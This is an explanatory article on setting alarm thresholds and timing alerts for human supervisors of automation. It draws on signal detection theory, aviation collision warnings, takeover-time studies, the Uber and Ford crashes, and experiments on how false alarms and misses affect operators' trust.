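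An alarm that detects more hazards can still lead to fewer being dealt with in time if it also gives more false alarms. In a hypothetical example, one alarm detects 99 percent of hazards but gives 100 false alarms for every real hazard. Its operator has little time for each alert and responds correctly to 60 percent of the true ones. A second alarm detects only 90 percent of hazards but gives five false alarms per hazard, and its operator responds correctly to 95 percent of the true alerts. The first operator deals with 59 percent of hazards in time (0.99 × 0.60), compared with 86 percent for the second (0.90 × 0.95).

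*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarizes Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person with a detector may do better than a person alone only if the detector's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Lowering the threshold to miss fewer hazards also raises the false-alarm rate, so it can make the whole system less safe.

The cost formula can account for this. If the operator responds correctly to only a fraction q of true alerts, each true alert prevents an average loss of qM instead of M, so the required likelihood ratio becomes [(1 − p) ÷ p] × A ÷ (qM). If the freezer owner sleeps through half the beeps, the required ratio doubles to about 8, and the best threshold rises from −14.1 °C to −13.6 °C. In practice, q also depends on the threshold, since people respond less to alarms that are usually false. A designer can't calculate the best setting without knowing how strong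 that effect is.

A lower threshold would make sense if the owner could check the freezer on her phone without getting out of bed, because a false alarm would inconvenience her less. Low thresholds suit operators who can check alerts quickly and accurately and have time to do so.

An operator should also change her own threshold when the detector gives an alert. The odds against an open door are 199 to 1 before the beep and about 6 to 1 after it, so the owner then needs much less further evidence, and a faint draught by the freezer might be enough. If the freezer stays silent, the odds rise to about 1,300 to 1, and she should need more evidence than usual. The breast-screening readers who may have demanded stronger evidence for unmarked features were therefore not necessarily irrational, but it is dangerous to demand too much more or not to look at all.

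*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that operators shift their own threshold towards the aid's verdict, but by less than the optimal amount. If so, improving the detector will help less than the mathematics predicts, because operators won't take full advantage of it.

### Unknown costs and changing conditions

One objection is that nobody knows the numbers needed to set the threshold. The base rate of a rare hazard is hard to measure, the harm of a death is hard to quantify, and both the risk of the hazard and the disruption caused by an alert can change from one minute to the next.

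In *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, Nadler, Young and Fisher compare three thresholds for a system that warns bus drivers of pedestrians. In their invented example, 100 miles of driving include 10 real threats and 100 harmless encounters. Striking a pedestrian costs $2 million, and the probability of a strike is 10 percent after a miss, 1 percent after a false alarm and 0.1 percent after a correct warning.

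| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| Lax | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

The middle threshold is the cheapest, assuming that 1 percent of false alarms lead to a strike. If the figure were 0.1 percent, the costs would be $420,000, $224,000 and $79,800, and the lax threshold would be by far the cheapest. The numbers are only illustrative, since even with the middle threshold a bus would hit somebody about once every 700 miles. Nadler and colleagues add that the probabilities would change as drivers adapted to the mixture of alerts.

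But any threshold implies a view of how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, even if the designer never estimates it. At −13 °C the freezer's likelihood ratio is about 20, and the odds against an open door are 199 to 1. Anyone who thinks that setting is ideal is therefore treating a needless beep as about a tenth as bad as a freezer full of spoiled food. Working backwards like this is a useful check, because people who can't estimate the ratio themselves may still recognise that the implied one is absurd.

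Rough estimates may also be good enough. If the door were left ajar only one night in 1,000, rather than one in 200, the ideal threshold would be −13 °C. An owner who chose that threshold after underestimating the base rate by a factor of five would pay about $33 over 200 nights instead of $25. That is a modest penalty for a large mistake, though a mistake by a factor of 1,000 would cost much more.

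The warning threshold should change as conditions change. Smith and Zhang (2004), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, reviewed warning systems for a US government research programme that aimed to adjust the threshold in cars. If cameras and other measurements show that a driver is watching the road, the car can delay or suppress its collision warning. If she is distracted, it can warn her much earlier. In terms of the formula, a warning prevents less harm when the driver would have braked anyway, so it needs stronger evidence to be worthwhile.

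The approach also makes an alarm harder to understand. A driver who gets a warning on Monday and none in the same traffic on Tuesday may not realise that the difference was where she was looking. Smith and Zhang warn that the car and the driver might react to each other in an unstable way. If the car adapts faster than the driver, she may become confused and frustrated.

Another response is to test a threshold and adjust it. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) describes how this happened with TCAS, which warns airline pilots of other aircraft on a collision course. The original rule relied on the predicted time to a collision, so it could miss two aircraft flying dangerously close together on parallel paths at the same speed, because neither was approaching the other. Engineers added further checks to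 address this. The rule also gave false alarms when a pilot climbed or descended quickly just before levelling off. Engineers adjusted thresholds to deal with unwanted alerts, and pilots were discouraged from approaching their assigned altitude so fast. Changing what people normally do may be easier than designing a detector to classify it as harmless.

Tuning works better for false alarms than for misses. An airport can run a new alerting system without showing its alerts to controllers, as the runway paper suggests, and might learn the system's false-alarm rate within weeks. But with five incursions per million operations, the airport could wait years to see enough of them to estimate the miss rate.

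Some alerting rules don't use a base rate. Winder and Kuchar compare three designs for aircraft landing on parallel runways in poor visibility. The Precision Runway Monitor alerts controllers when an aircraft enters a forbidden strip between the two approach paths, whether or not it threatens another aircraft. A NASA design alerts pilots only when it predicts a near collision. An MIT design repeatedly calculates how likely a collision would be if the pilot began an escape manoeuvre now, and sounds the alert when that probability reaches 1 in 1,000.

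With the MIT rule, the designer sets the level of safety directly, which is attractive when a miss could kill hundreds of people. But the designer loses direct control over false alarms, because an escape route can become risky even when the aircraft would never have collided. Winder and Kuchar doubt that any of the three approaches will be satisfactory in its pure form. They recommend considering safety, false alarms and operators' views of the alerts together from the start.

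Many hazards are also a matter of degree. US air traffic rules define a conflict as two aircraft within five nautical miles horizontally, so standard signal detection theory counts an alert at 5.1 miles as entirely false. Fuzzy signal detection theory, proposed by Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, instead gives each event a value from 0 (safe) to 1 (clearly unsafe). If an event has a value of 0.8, a full alert counts as 0.8 of a hit and 0.2 of a false alarm. This penalizes a system less for reporting near-conflicts, but someone still has to decide what value to give an event at 5.1 miles.

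### Kuchar's curves

On an ordinary ROC curve, every detected hazard counts as a success, even if it is detected too late to help. Kuchar developed a version for alerting systems, the system operating characteristic (SOC) curve, which plots successful alerts against false alarms. An alert is successful only if it leads to the hazard being avoided. The SOC curve therefore depends on how long the operator needs to respond, how long it takes to pass on instructions and how quickly the aircraft or vehicle can change course.

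Engineers generate the curve by simulating many possible encounters with random variations, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Simulation also helps them count false alarms, which Winder and Kuchar define as alerts that weren't needed to prevent the hazard. In real life, once a pilot has responded to an alert, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In a simulation, engineers can run the same encounter with and without the alert. The alert was false if the aircraft miss each other without it, and successful if they collide without it but miss each other with it.

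Pilots and controllers can't rerun the flight, so they judge alerts on what they saw. Winder and Kuchar call an alert or a silence "perceived incorrect" if an operator believes the system should have made a better decision with the information it had. A necessary alert can seem incorrect if the pilot turns away early and the other aircraft then passes at what looks like a comfortable distance. Winder and Kuchar argue that operators may later lose confidence in the system because such events have accumulated. Operators may therefore stop trusting a system even if its threshold looks good on an SOC curve.

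Engineers can draw the curve before anyone has agreed on a base rate or on how bad each kind of error is. The curve also shows when no threshold is good enough. For the Precision Runway Monitor, simulations showed that the chance of safely resolving a dangerous deviation was too low when runways were less than 3,400 feet apart, so the system was restricted to runways at least that far apart.

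## How early to alert, and when the machine must act itself

A well-chosen threshold does no good if the alert comes too late. Suppose the freezer's owner is in a meeting at work, a 40-minute drive from home, when she gets a message that the door is open. If the food will stay frozen for three more hours, she can finish the meeting first. If it will thaw in half an hour, she can't get home in time to save it.

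In research on automated cars, the time budget is the time between an alert and the collision, or the point where the automation can no longer cope. The supervisor uses part of it to notice the alert, decide what to do and start doing it. The machine then needs time to respond, since a car can't stop instantly. If the supervisor and the machine together take longer than the time budget, the alert can't prevent the harm, though it may still reduce it.

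### The time budget in Tempe

A car travelling at speed v and braking with a constant deceleration a covers a distance of v²/2a before it stops. At its original speed it would have covered that distance in v/2a seconds. The time the driver has to react is therefore

time to react = T − v/2a

where T is how many seconds away the obstacle is at the car's present speed. The Uber car was travelling at about 20 m/s, and police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road, according to the NTSB. Braking therefore uses about 1.1 seconds of the budget.

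The table applies this to several possible alerts. Its last column assumes that the operator brakes fully two seconds after the alert.

| Alert | Seconds before impact | Time to react and still stop | Impact speed after a two-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any object in the road ahead | 5.6 | 4.5 s | Car stops |
| Operator has looked away for three seconds | About 3 | 1.9 s | 14 mph |
| Volvo's factory warning | 2.5 | 1.4 s | 33 mph |
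| Object partly in the car's lane | 1.5 | 0.4 s | 45 mph |
| Software recognises an emergency | 1.2 | 0.1 s | 45 mph |

These figures are approximate because real brakes take a moment to reach full force, a driver can also steer, and even slowing the car gives a pedestrian more time to get clear. But an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have left the driver a tenth of a second to react, which is too short for anyone.

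Uber's software had no such delay in reacting, but it braked less effectively than a person could. Within the limits Uber had set on its braking, stopping from 20 m/s takes about 42 metres, or 2.1 seconds of the budget. Even if the software had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39 mph. Full braking from the same moment would have stopped it just in time. Removing action suppression would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed the braking limits.

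### Earlier alerts rest on weaker predictions

An earlier alert gives the supervisor more time to respond, but it relies on predicting further ahead, which is less accurate. Suppose the software's estimate of how fast a pedestrian is crossing the road is typically wrong by 0.5 m/s. Its prediction of her position will be off by about half a metre one second ahead and 2.5 metres five seconds ahead, which is wider than most cars. She is also more likely to stop, turn back or wave the car through within five seconds than within one.

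An alert five seconds ahead must therefore cover many people who might end up in front of the car, most of whom won't. Ford told US investigators about a similar problem with its sensors, which are more likely to pick the wrong target at longer ranges. Those ranges matter more at higher speeds (NTSB, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026).

The best time to alert is therefore a compromise, because waiting longer gives the system better evidence but leaves the supervisor less time to act on it.

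### How long people take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers had to take control back from an automated car. Takeover time was counted from the alert, or from the event itself if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 sets of results.

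Takeover time depends partly on how much time drivers think they have. It averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they were probably in no hurry.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of cause and effect.

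| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone* | −1.41 s |

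*Five or fewer studies.

The improvement on the second takeover is a reason to distrust low averages, because participants who have just practised a takeover expect another, whereas a real supervisor may not have had one for months. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. However, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calculated an average of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Drivers may well be that fast when they are watching the road and ready to intervene, but that is also when they least need an alert.

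In Tempe, an operator with the average reaction time for urgent situations would have needed an alert about 3.4 seconds before impact to stop the car. At that point the software was still switching its classification between "vehicle" and "other". The factory warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for that operator to stop completely, though Volvo's automatic braking would also have helped.

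Designing for the average would still leave many people too little time. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, with its long tail of slow responses, about one in 20 would have needed seven seconds or more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from the outliers.

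### Regaining control without understanding

Martens and Zhang also note that the 2019 analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver can grab the wheel before she understands why she needs to. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time people took to get their hands and feet ready varied little between situations, perhaps because this is largely a reflex. The time needed to work out what is happening depends much more on the situation. Liang and colleagues therefore count a takeover only from the driver's first conscious input, usually when she turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

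Even after looking back at the road, a driver may not be ready to respond to a hazard. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB describes, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds away just after drivers looked back at the road. Those who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond, and they crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and never crashed. These people were driving the car themselves, so they had less to catch up on than someone who has been watching a film while the car drove itself.

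Expectation also affects whether people notice hazards. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard. They missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards. An alert gives a driver a reason to expect trouble, which should help, particularly if the alert also indicates where to look.

Drivers need extra time to understand what is happening. Researchers often give distracted drivers seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers given that long still had low awareness of the situation. Liang and colleagues tabulate studies that recommend between 5 and 15 seconds, and calculate from them an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond it.

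That buffer is probably less informative than it looks. Eight of the eleven studies recommended at least the longest time budget they had tested, and two of those eight had tested only one budget. Their recommendations may partly reflect which budgets the researchers happened to test. Li and colleagues got a lower figure from a collision-based test. They compared buffers of three to six seconds, and four seconds was the shortest that met their target collision rate.

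Alerting a driver too early can make outcomes worse. A driver who gets a takeover request long before anything is visible may think it is a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the warning time grows beyond the time the driver needs to take over, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. Cameras that track a driver's gaze could help with this, but the prediction may be wrong, and the most dangerous error is underestimating how long a distracted driver needs.

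### Alerts in stages

A designer can have the system give a mild early alert to prepare the supervisor, then a stronger one if the evidence grows.

TCAS, the airliner collision-avoidance system, first issues a traffic advisory, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, depending on altitude. The crew looks for the other aircraft and prepares to act. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, instructing the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. The pilot doesn't have to work out which way to go, which leaves more time for flying. TCAS withholds resolution advisories close to the ground, as it did before the 2025 collision near Washington.

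The two stages can have different thresholds because a false alarm does more harm at the second. A needless traffic advisory takes a few seconds of attention, while a needless resolution advisory may send an airliner into an abrupt climb. The first alert can also speed up the response to the second, since drivers who could anticipate a takeover request responded about half a second faster.

The weakness of this approach is that less disruptive alerts are sent more often, including when they aren't needed. Suppose the freezer could send a silent message at 3 a.m., and its owner considers a needless message a twentieth as bad as a needless beep. By the cost formula, the best threshold for the message is about −16.1 °C, compared with −14.1 °C for the beep. She would get a needless message about one night in six. She may soon stop reading the messages, and the first stage would no longer prepare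 her for anything.

### If nobody responds

A staged system also needs a final step that doesn't depend on the supervisor. UN Regulation 157 provides one for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. When such a car reaches a limit, it issues a transition demand (the regulation's term for a takeover request) and suspends whatever the driver was doing on its built-in screens. The car keeps driving, and if the driver hasn't taken over after at least ten seconds, it brings itself to a stop.

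Amendments in force since January 2023 allow these systems to operate at up to 130 km/h and to change lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a summary of the regulation's revisions. At that speed, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. A system can give ten seconds' notice of a motorway exit, but not of a tyre that has just fallen off the lorry in front. The regulation therefore requires the car to handle an emergency itself, even during a transition demand. The ten seconds give the driver a chance to take over, but safety shouldn't depend on her doing so.

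UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. The car must check that the driver stays engaged, strengthen its warnings if she doesn't respond, and finally slow to a stop.

A transition demand begins when the car detects its own limit, while the warnings under Regulation 171 begin when the driver stops paying attention. An attention warning, like the chime that Uber added after the crash, can help even if the car has missed a hazard. But if the driver looks attentive and the car hasn't detected the hazard, neither the transition demand nor the warnings will start.

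### Two crashes at highway speed

Two crashes in early 2024 show the value and limits of attention warnings. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, which the driver must supervise. A camera tracks the driver's gaze, and the car alerts the driver if she looks away from the road for five continuous seconds.

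The San Antonio driver received two of these alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the stopped Honda would have been in view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. If he braked at 1 g, the second alert left him about six seconds to react and still stop. But he looked at the road for only about one second of the last five, mostly because he was looking at the navigation screen. His final glance ahead lasted 0.2 seconds, and he never braked.

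The alert came early enough, but it didn't keep his attention on the road. In Ford's design, a brief glance ahead restarted the five-second timer. The NTSB recommended that Ford also detect short distractions that add up over a longer period. A chime three seconds before impact might not have been enough in Tempe either, because an operator can look up, see nothing alarming and look down again.

In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen for the last five seconds. She was probably holding a phone in front of the windscreen, where the system couldn't tell whether she was looking at the phone or the road. She was also drunk and driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

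The car detected the stopped Hyundai Elantra only about 0.4 seconds before impact. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, though the NTSB couldn't establish whether the driver received it. The car did not brake because the system's confidence that the object was a threat was too low. Even instant full braking at that point would have reduced the impact speed only to roughly 60 mph.

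A faster car leaves less time to react because it reaches the obstacle sooner and needs more distance to brake. The Philadelphia driver had a sight line of at least 524 feet, if no other vehicle blocked it. At 71 mph, the car would cover that in about 5 seconds, including 1.6 seconds' worth of braking distance at 1 g. At the 45 mph speed limit, it would take 7.9 seconds, including 1.0 for the braking distance. Obeying the limit would therefore have doubled the time to react, from about 3.4 seconds to 6.9. A car in front had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash and may have hidden them for part of that time.

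### Warning or braking?

Automatic braking has one large advantage over a warning: it doesn't have to wait for a person to react. At the car's speed in the Tempe crash, automatic braking would have had to start about 1.1 seconds before impact to bring the car to a full stop, while a warning to an average driver would have had to sound about 3.4 seconds before impact. An automatic system can therefore gather evidence for about two more seconds, which partly offsets the more serious consequences of its false alarms.

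Automatic braking also did better than warning alone in crash data. A 2017 study of police-reported crashes by Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars with these systems to the same models without them. Cars with warning alone ran into the vehicle in front 27 percent less often, and cars with both warning and automatic braking did so 50 percent less often. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20 and 56 percent. The exact gap between the systems is uncertain, because each was fitted to different models and people who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully, but it is large, particularly for crashes with injuries.

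The benefit also depends on the conditions. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that automatic braking with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall, but found no evidence that it helped on dark roads without street lights or where the speed limit was 50 mph or more. A supervisor may therefore be relying on automatic braking where it helps least.

The main argument against letting the machine act is that it may brake when it shouldn't, which Uber also feared. In February 2022, US regulators opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Complaints are a poor measure of how often a fault occurs, since many drivers never report one and others may complain about justified braking.

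Ford responded to this risk by restricting its system. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that it feared the system would mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars. Collision warning and emergency braking had no such cut-off, but Ford did not expect that generation of sensors to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to trigger braking at night and at high speed.

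This may be a reasonable choice about false alarms, but it leaves the driver responsible for a hazard she may expect the car to handle. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph restriction, and a driver who has often seen her car slow for moving traffic has little reason to suspect that it might not slow for a stopped car. Drivers could also use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off. The NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is engaged.

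### The US braking rule

In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted FMVSS 127, a rule that would require both a warning and automatic braking on all new light vehicles in the United States. Most vehicles must comply by September 2029. According to the NTSB, cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph, and pedestrians at up to 45.4 mph. The requirements for vehicles ahead also apply at night.

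Between 62 and 90.1 mph, the rule requires the brakes to activate but doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. The NTSB calculated that if a car can stop just in time from 62 mph, braking at the same distance from 74 mph would slow it to about 39 mph before it hit a stationary vehicle. That would reduce the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. But a car that began braking a moment before impact would also meet the requirement at 74 mph, with almost no benefit.

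The rule's future is uncertain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review it. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA clarified the warning requirements and corrected a pedestrian test, but denied the carmakers' other requests. In January 2025, NHTSA delayed the effective date of those amendments in a document with the same title. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that carmakers still didn't know whether the rule would take effect, when, or in what form.

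### When an alert cannot be the safeguard

An alert cannot be the safeguard if, by the time the system has enough evidence to justify one, too little time remains for the supervisor and the machine to respond. The time allowed for the supervisor should be enough for a slow response from someone who was doing something else. A test with attentive volunteers who have just practised will underestimate how long that takes.

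In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and braking alone needed 1.1 seconds. No better alert sound or training could have enabled the operator to react in the remaining 0.1 seconds. Uber would have had to let the car brake hard by itself, alert the operator on weaker evidence, or drive the car more slowly to give everyone more time.

Slowing down is easy to overlook because it seems less decisive than an alert or an emergency stop. Suppose the Uber car had begun braking gently, at 2 m/s², when its classification of the object started switching 3.8 seconds before impact. Two seconds later, the operator would still have had about 1.6 seconds to react and stop in time, compared with 0.7 seconds if the car had not slowed. If the hazard had turned out to be harmless, the car would have lost only about 9 mph. Gentle braking would be tiresome if it happened every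 few hundred metres, but it requires much less certainty about a hazard than emergency braking does.

A lower speed limit for the automation also gives the driver more time to react. If a system reliably recognises a hazard 50 metres away, a driver travelling at 45 mph has 1.4 seconds to react and still stop in time. At 25 mph she has about 3.8 seconds, which is longer than the average takeover time but not long enough for every distracted driver. Where even that is too short, the system should operate only if it can avoid the hazard without her.

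## How false alarms and misses change what operators do

An alert that leaves plenty of time to respond can still fail if the operator has stopped believing the system's alerts. Operators learn from a system's record, so its past errors affect how they respond to alerts and how closely they watch for trouble when there are none.

### Meyer's prediction

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, argued in 2004 that compliance with alerts and reliance on the system's silence should depend on different information. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain why in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. An operator who hears an alert needs to know the positive predictive value, the probability that the alert is true, while one who hears nothing needs to know the negative predictive value, the probability that nothing is wrong.

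False alarms mainly lower the positive predictive value, so they should reduce compliance but not reliance. Misses mainly lower the negative predictive value, so they should reduce only reliance.

Suppose the freezer beeps on 25 percent of nights when the door is shut, instead of 2.5 percent, while still detecting 85 percent of open doors. The share of beeps that are correct drops from about one in seven to about one in 60. But on a silent night, the odds that the door is shut only fall from about 1,300 to 1 to about 1,000 to 1. The owner might reasonably stop hurrying downstairs when it beeps, but she has no new reason to check the thermometer on quiet nights.

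If Meyer's prediction holds, a designer who sets a low threshold makes operators doubt the alerts but still leaves them free to do other work between alerts.

### Pilots and simulated drones

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) describe two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. They flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and monitored gauges for system failures. An automated aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure. The imperfect aids were right 80 or 64 percent of the time, according to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

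With the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer performance on system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent", much as Meyer's analysis predicts. In a later paper with a colleague, however, they said the same data only partly supported independence, because false alarms had seemed to affect both compliance and reliance.

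Eye tracking shows more directly what pilots were doing. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots in four groups flew a similar simulation. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids described as 60 percent reliable. Each pilot faced ten system failures. One imperfect aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

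| Aid | Share of time looking at the gauges (when not busy) | First look at the gauges after an alert (when busy) | Failures detected (when busy) | Response time (when busy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | – | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 6% | 4.5 s | 100% | 4.8 s |
| Mostly false alarms | 11% | 16 s | 42% | 23.3 s |
| Mostly misses | 19% | 4.0 s | 58% | 14.8 s |

Much of this fits the prediction. Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at the gauges as promptly after an alert as those with a perfect aid, so their compliance was intact. But they spent more time watching the gauges between alerts, which left less time for the ground search. Pilots whose aid mostly gave false alarms took four times as long to look, then spent about seven seconds longer checking the gauges before they responded.

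In one result that doesn't fit the others, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid watched the gauges between alerts about twice as much as pilots with a perfect aid, even though the false-alarm-prone aid announced nearly every failure. The researchers suggest that false alarms had made these pilots suspicious of the whole system.

Busy pilots with either imperfect aid also detected fewer failures than pilots with no aid. The exact percentages are unreliable, because each group had only about ten pilots and each pilot faced few failures. When pilots weren't busy, though, every group detected every failure, and all three aids cut the response time from about 7 seconds to between 2 and 3.5 seconds.

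### Thirty-two students and a difficult gauge

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed a stronger test, described in their 2006 report *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which became a journal article in 2007. They asked 32 undergraduates to use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Students had to work out the gauge's value and compare it with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. After practice, each student did 80 trials, and the gauge left its range in half of them.

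The researchers again compared no aid, a perfect aid and two aids that were right 60 percent of the time. This time each imperfect aid made only one kind of error, and the researchers told the students which kind to expect.

| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | True alerts | Average response time | Students' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 100% | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
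| False alarms only | 72 | 56% | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Misses only | 8 | 100% | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Misses didn't reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, and they were slower and less accurate than students who had no aid.

To measure reliance, Dixon and colleagues looked at the joystick task in the seconds before any failure or alert. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded. But their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 with the miss-prone aid and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The gap between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. Even so, false alarms clearly made students worse at tracking while the aid was silent, contrary to Meyer's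 analysis.

This is good evidence against full independence, but the experiment's design was extreme. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in nine trials out of ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the trial began. Students could therefore expect an alert at any moment, and may have been reading the gauge to prepare for it rather than because they distrusted the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation, but noted that preparation should have made students respond faster, and they responded more slowly.

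### Are the two responses independent?

Wiczorek and colleagues report that Rice and McCarley (2011) found the same asymmetry. False alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. Rice and McCarley suggested that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. The freezer's owner notices a needless beep at 3 a.m., but if the alarm misses an open door and someone else shuts it at breakfast, she may never know.

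Wiczorek and colleagues tested this explanation in 2012 with 60 students, who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images of nine digits. Before each image, the students saw either a red cue, which indicated that the digit was present, or a green cue, which indicated that it was absent. They learned after every answer whether it was right, so both kinds of error were equally visible. For two groups, the researchers kept the red cues 90 percent correct and made the green cues either 75 or 95 percent correct. For the other two, they kept the green cues at 90 percent and varied the red ones.

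Compliance was measured by how much more readily students reported the digit after a red cue than with no cue, and reliance by how much less readily they reported it after a green cue. Compliance was about the same whether the green cues were 75 or 95 percent correct, but reliance depended on how often the red cues were correct. Students also used the green cues when 95 percent of the red cues were correct, but disregarded them altogether when only 75 percent were, even though nine in ten green cues were right.

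So false alarms can reduce operators' reliance on a system even if misses are just as easy to see. Wiczorek and colleagues offer two other explanations. People may pay more attention to alerts than to silences, however clearly both are displayed. They may also fear causing a miss, and so check for themselves whenever they have any doubt about the system.

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) found the asymmetry in students' response times and thresholds, but not in their reported confidence. It describes compliance and reliance as separate but related forms of trust, which seems the best reading of the evidence so far. Meyer's distinction is useful because misses consistently leave compliance unchanged, but a designer shouldn't assume that a system that gives many false alarms but never misses will free its operator from watching.

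### Which error does more harm?

Dixon and colleagues make the strongest case that false alarms do more harm than misses. In their experiment, false alarms damaged both responses. They hurt performance on the monitoring task more than misses did, and on the joystick task at least as much.

Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite when student pilots did a tracking task while watching a cockpit display for other aircraft on a collision course. Twelve pilots had an alert that made ten false alarms and ten misses for every 80 aircraft. Another twelve had an alert with a lower threshold, which made 16 false alarms and four misses. The pilots with more false alarms tracked better and were better at telling conflicts from safe encounters (a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89). They were up to a second slower in some conditions, but not overall.

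Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. The second alert was slightly more sensitive, but they doubted that this was enough. Pilots who took longer to respond may have judged better because the aircraft were closer by then and their paths were clearer. The comparison was also between two separate experiments with different pilots, so it is weaker evidence than if the researchers had randomly assigned pilots to the two alerts.

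Gérard and Manzey (2010) also doubted that false alarms are as bad as people suppose. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, Gérard and Manzey found that a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of true alerts.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we compare how informative the alerts were. In the experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, the lower threshold avoided six misses, and the share of true alerts fell only from 78 to about 70 percent. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, half the trials contained a failure, so a student knew before any alert that the chance of one was 50 percent. Each of the 72 alerts that students got from the false-alarm-prone aid raised that chance to only 56 percent, which hardly justifies an interruption.

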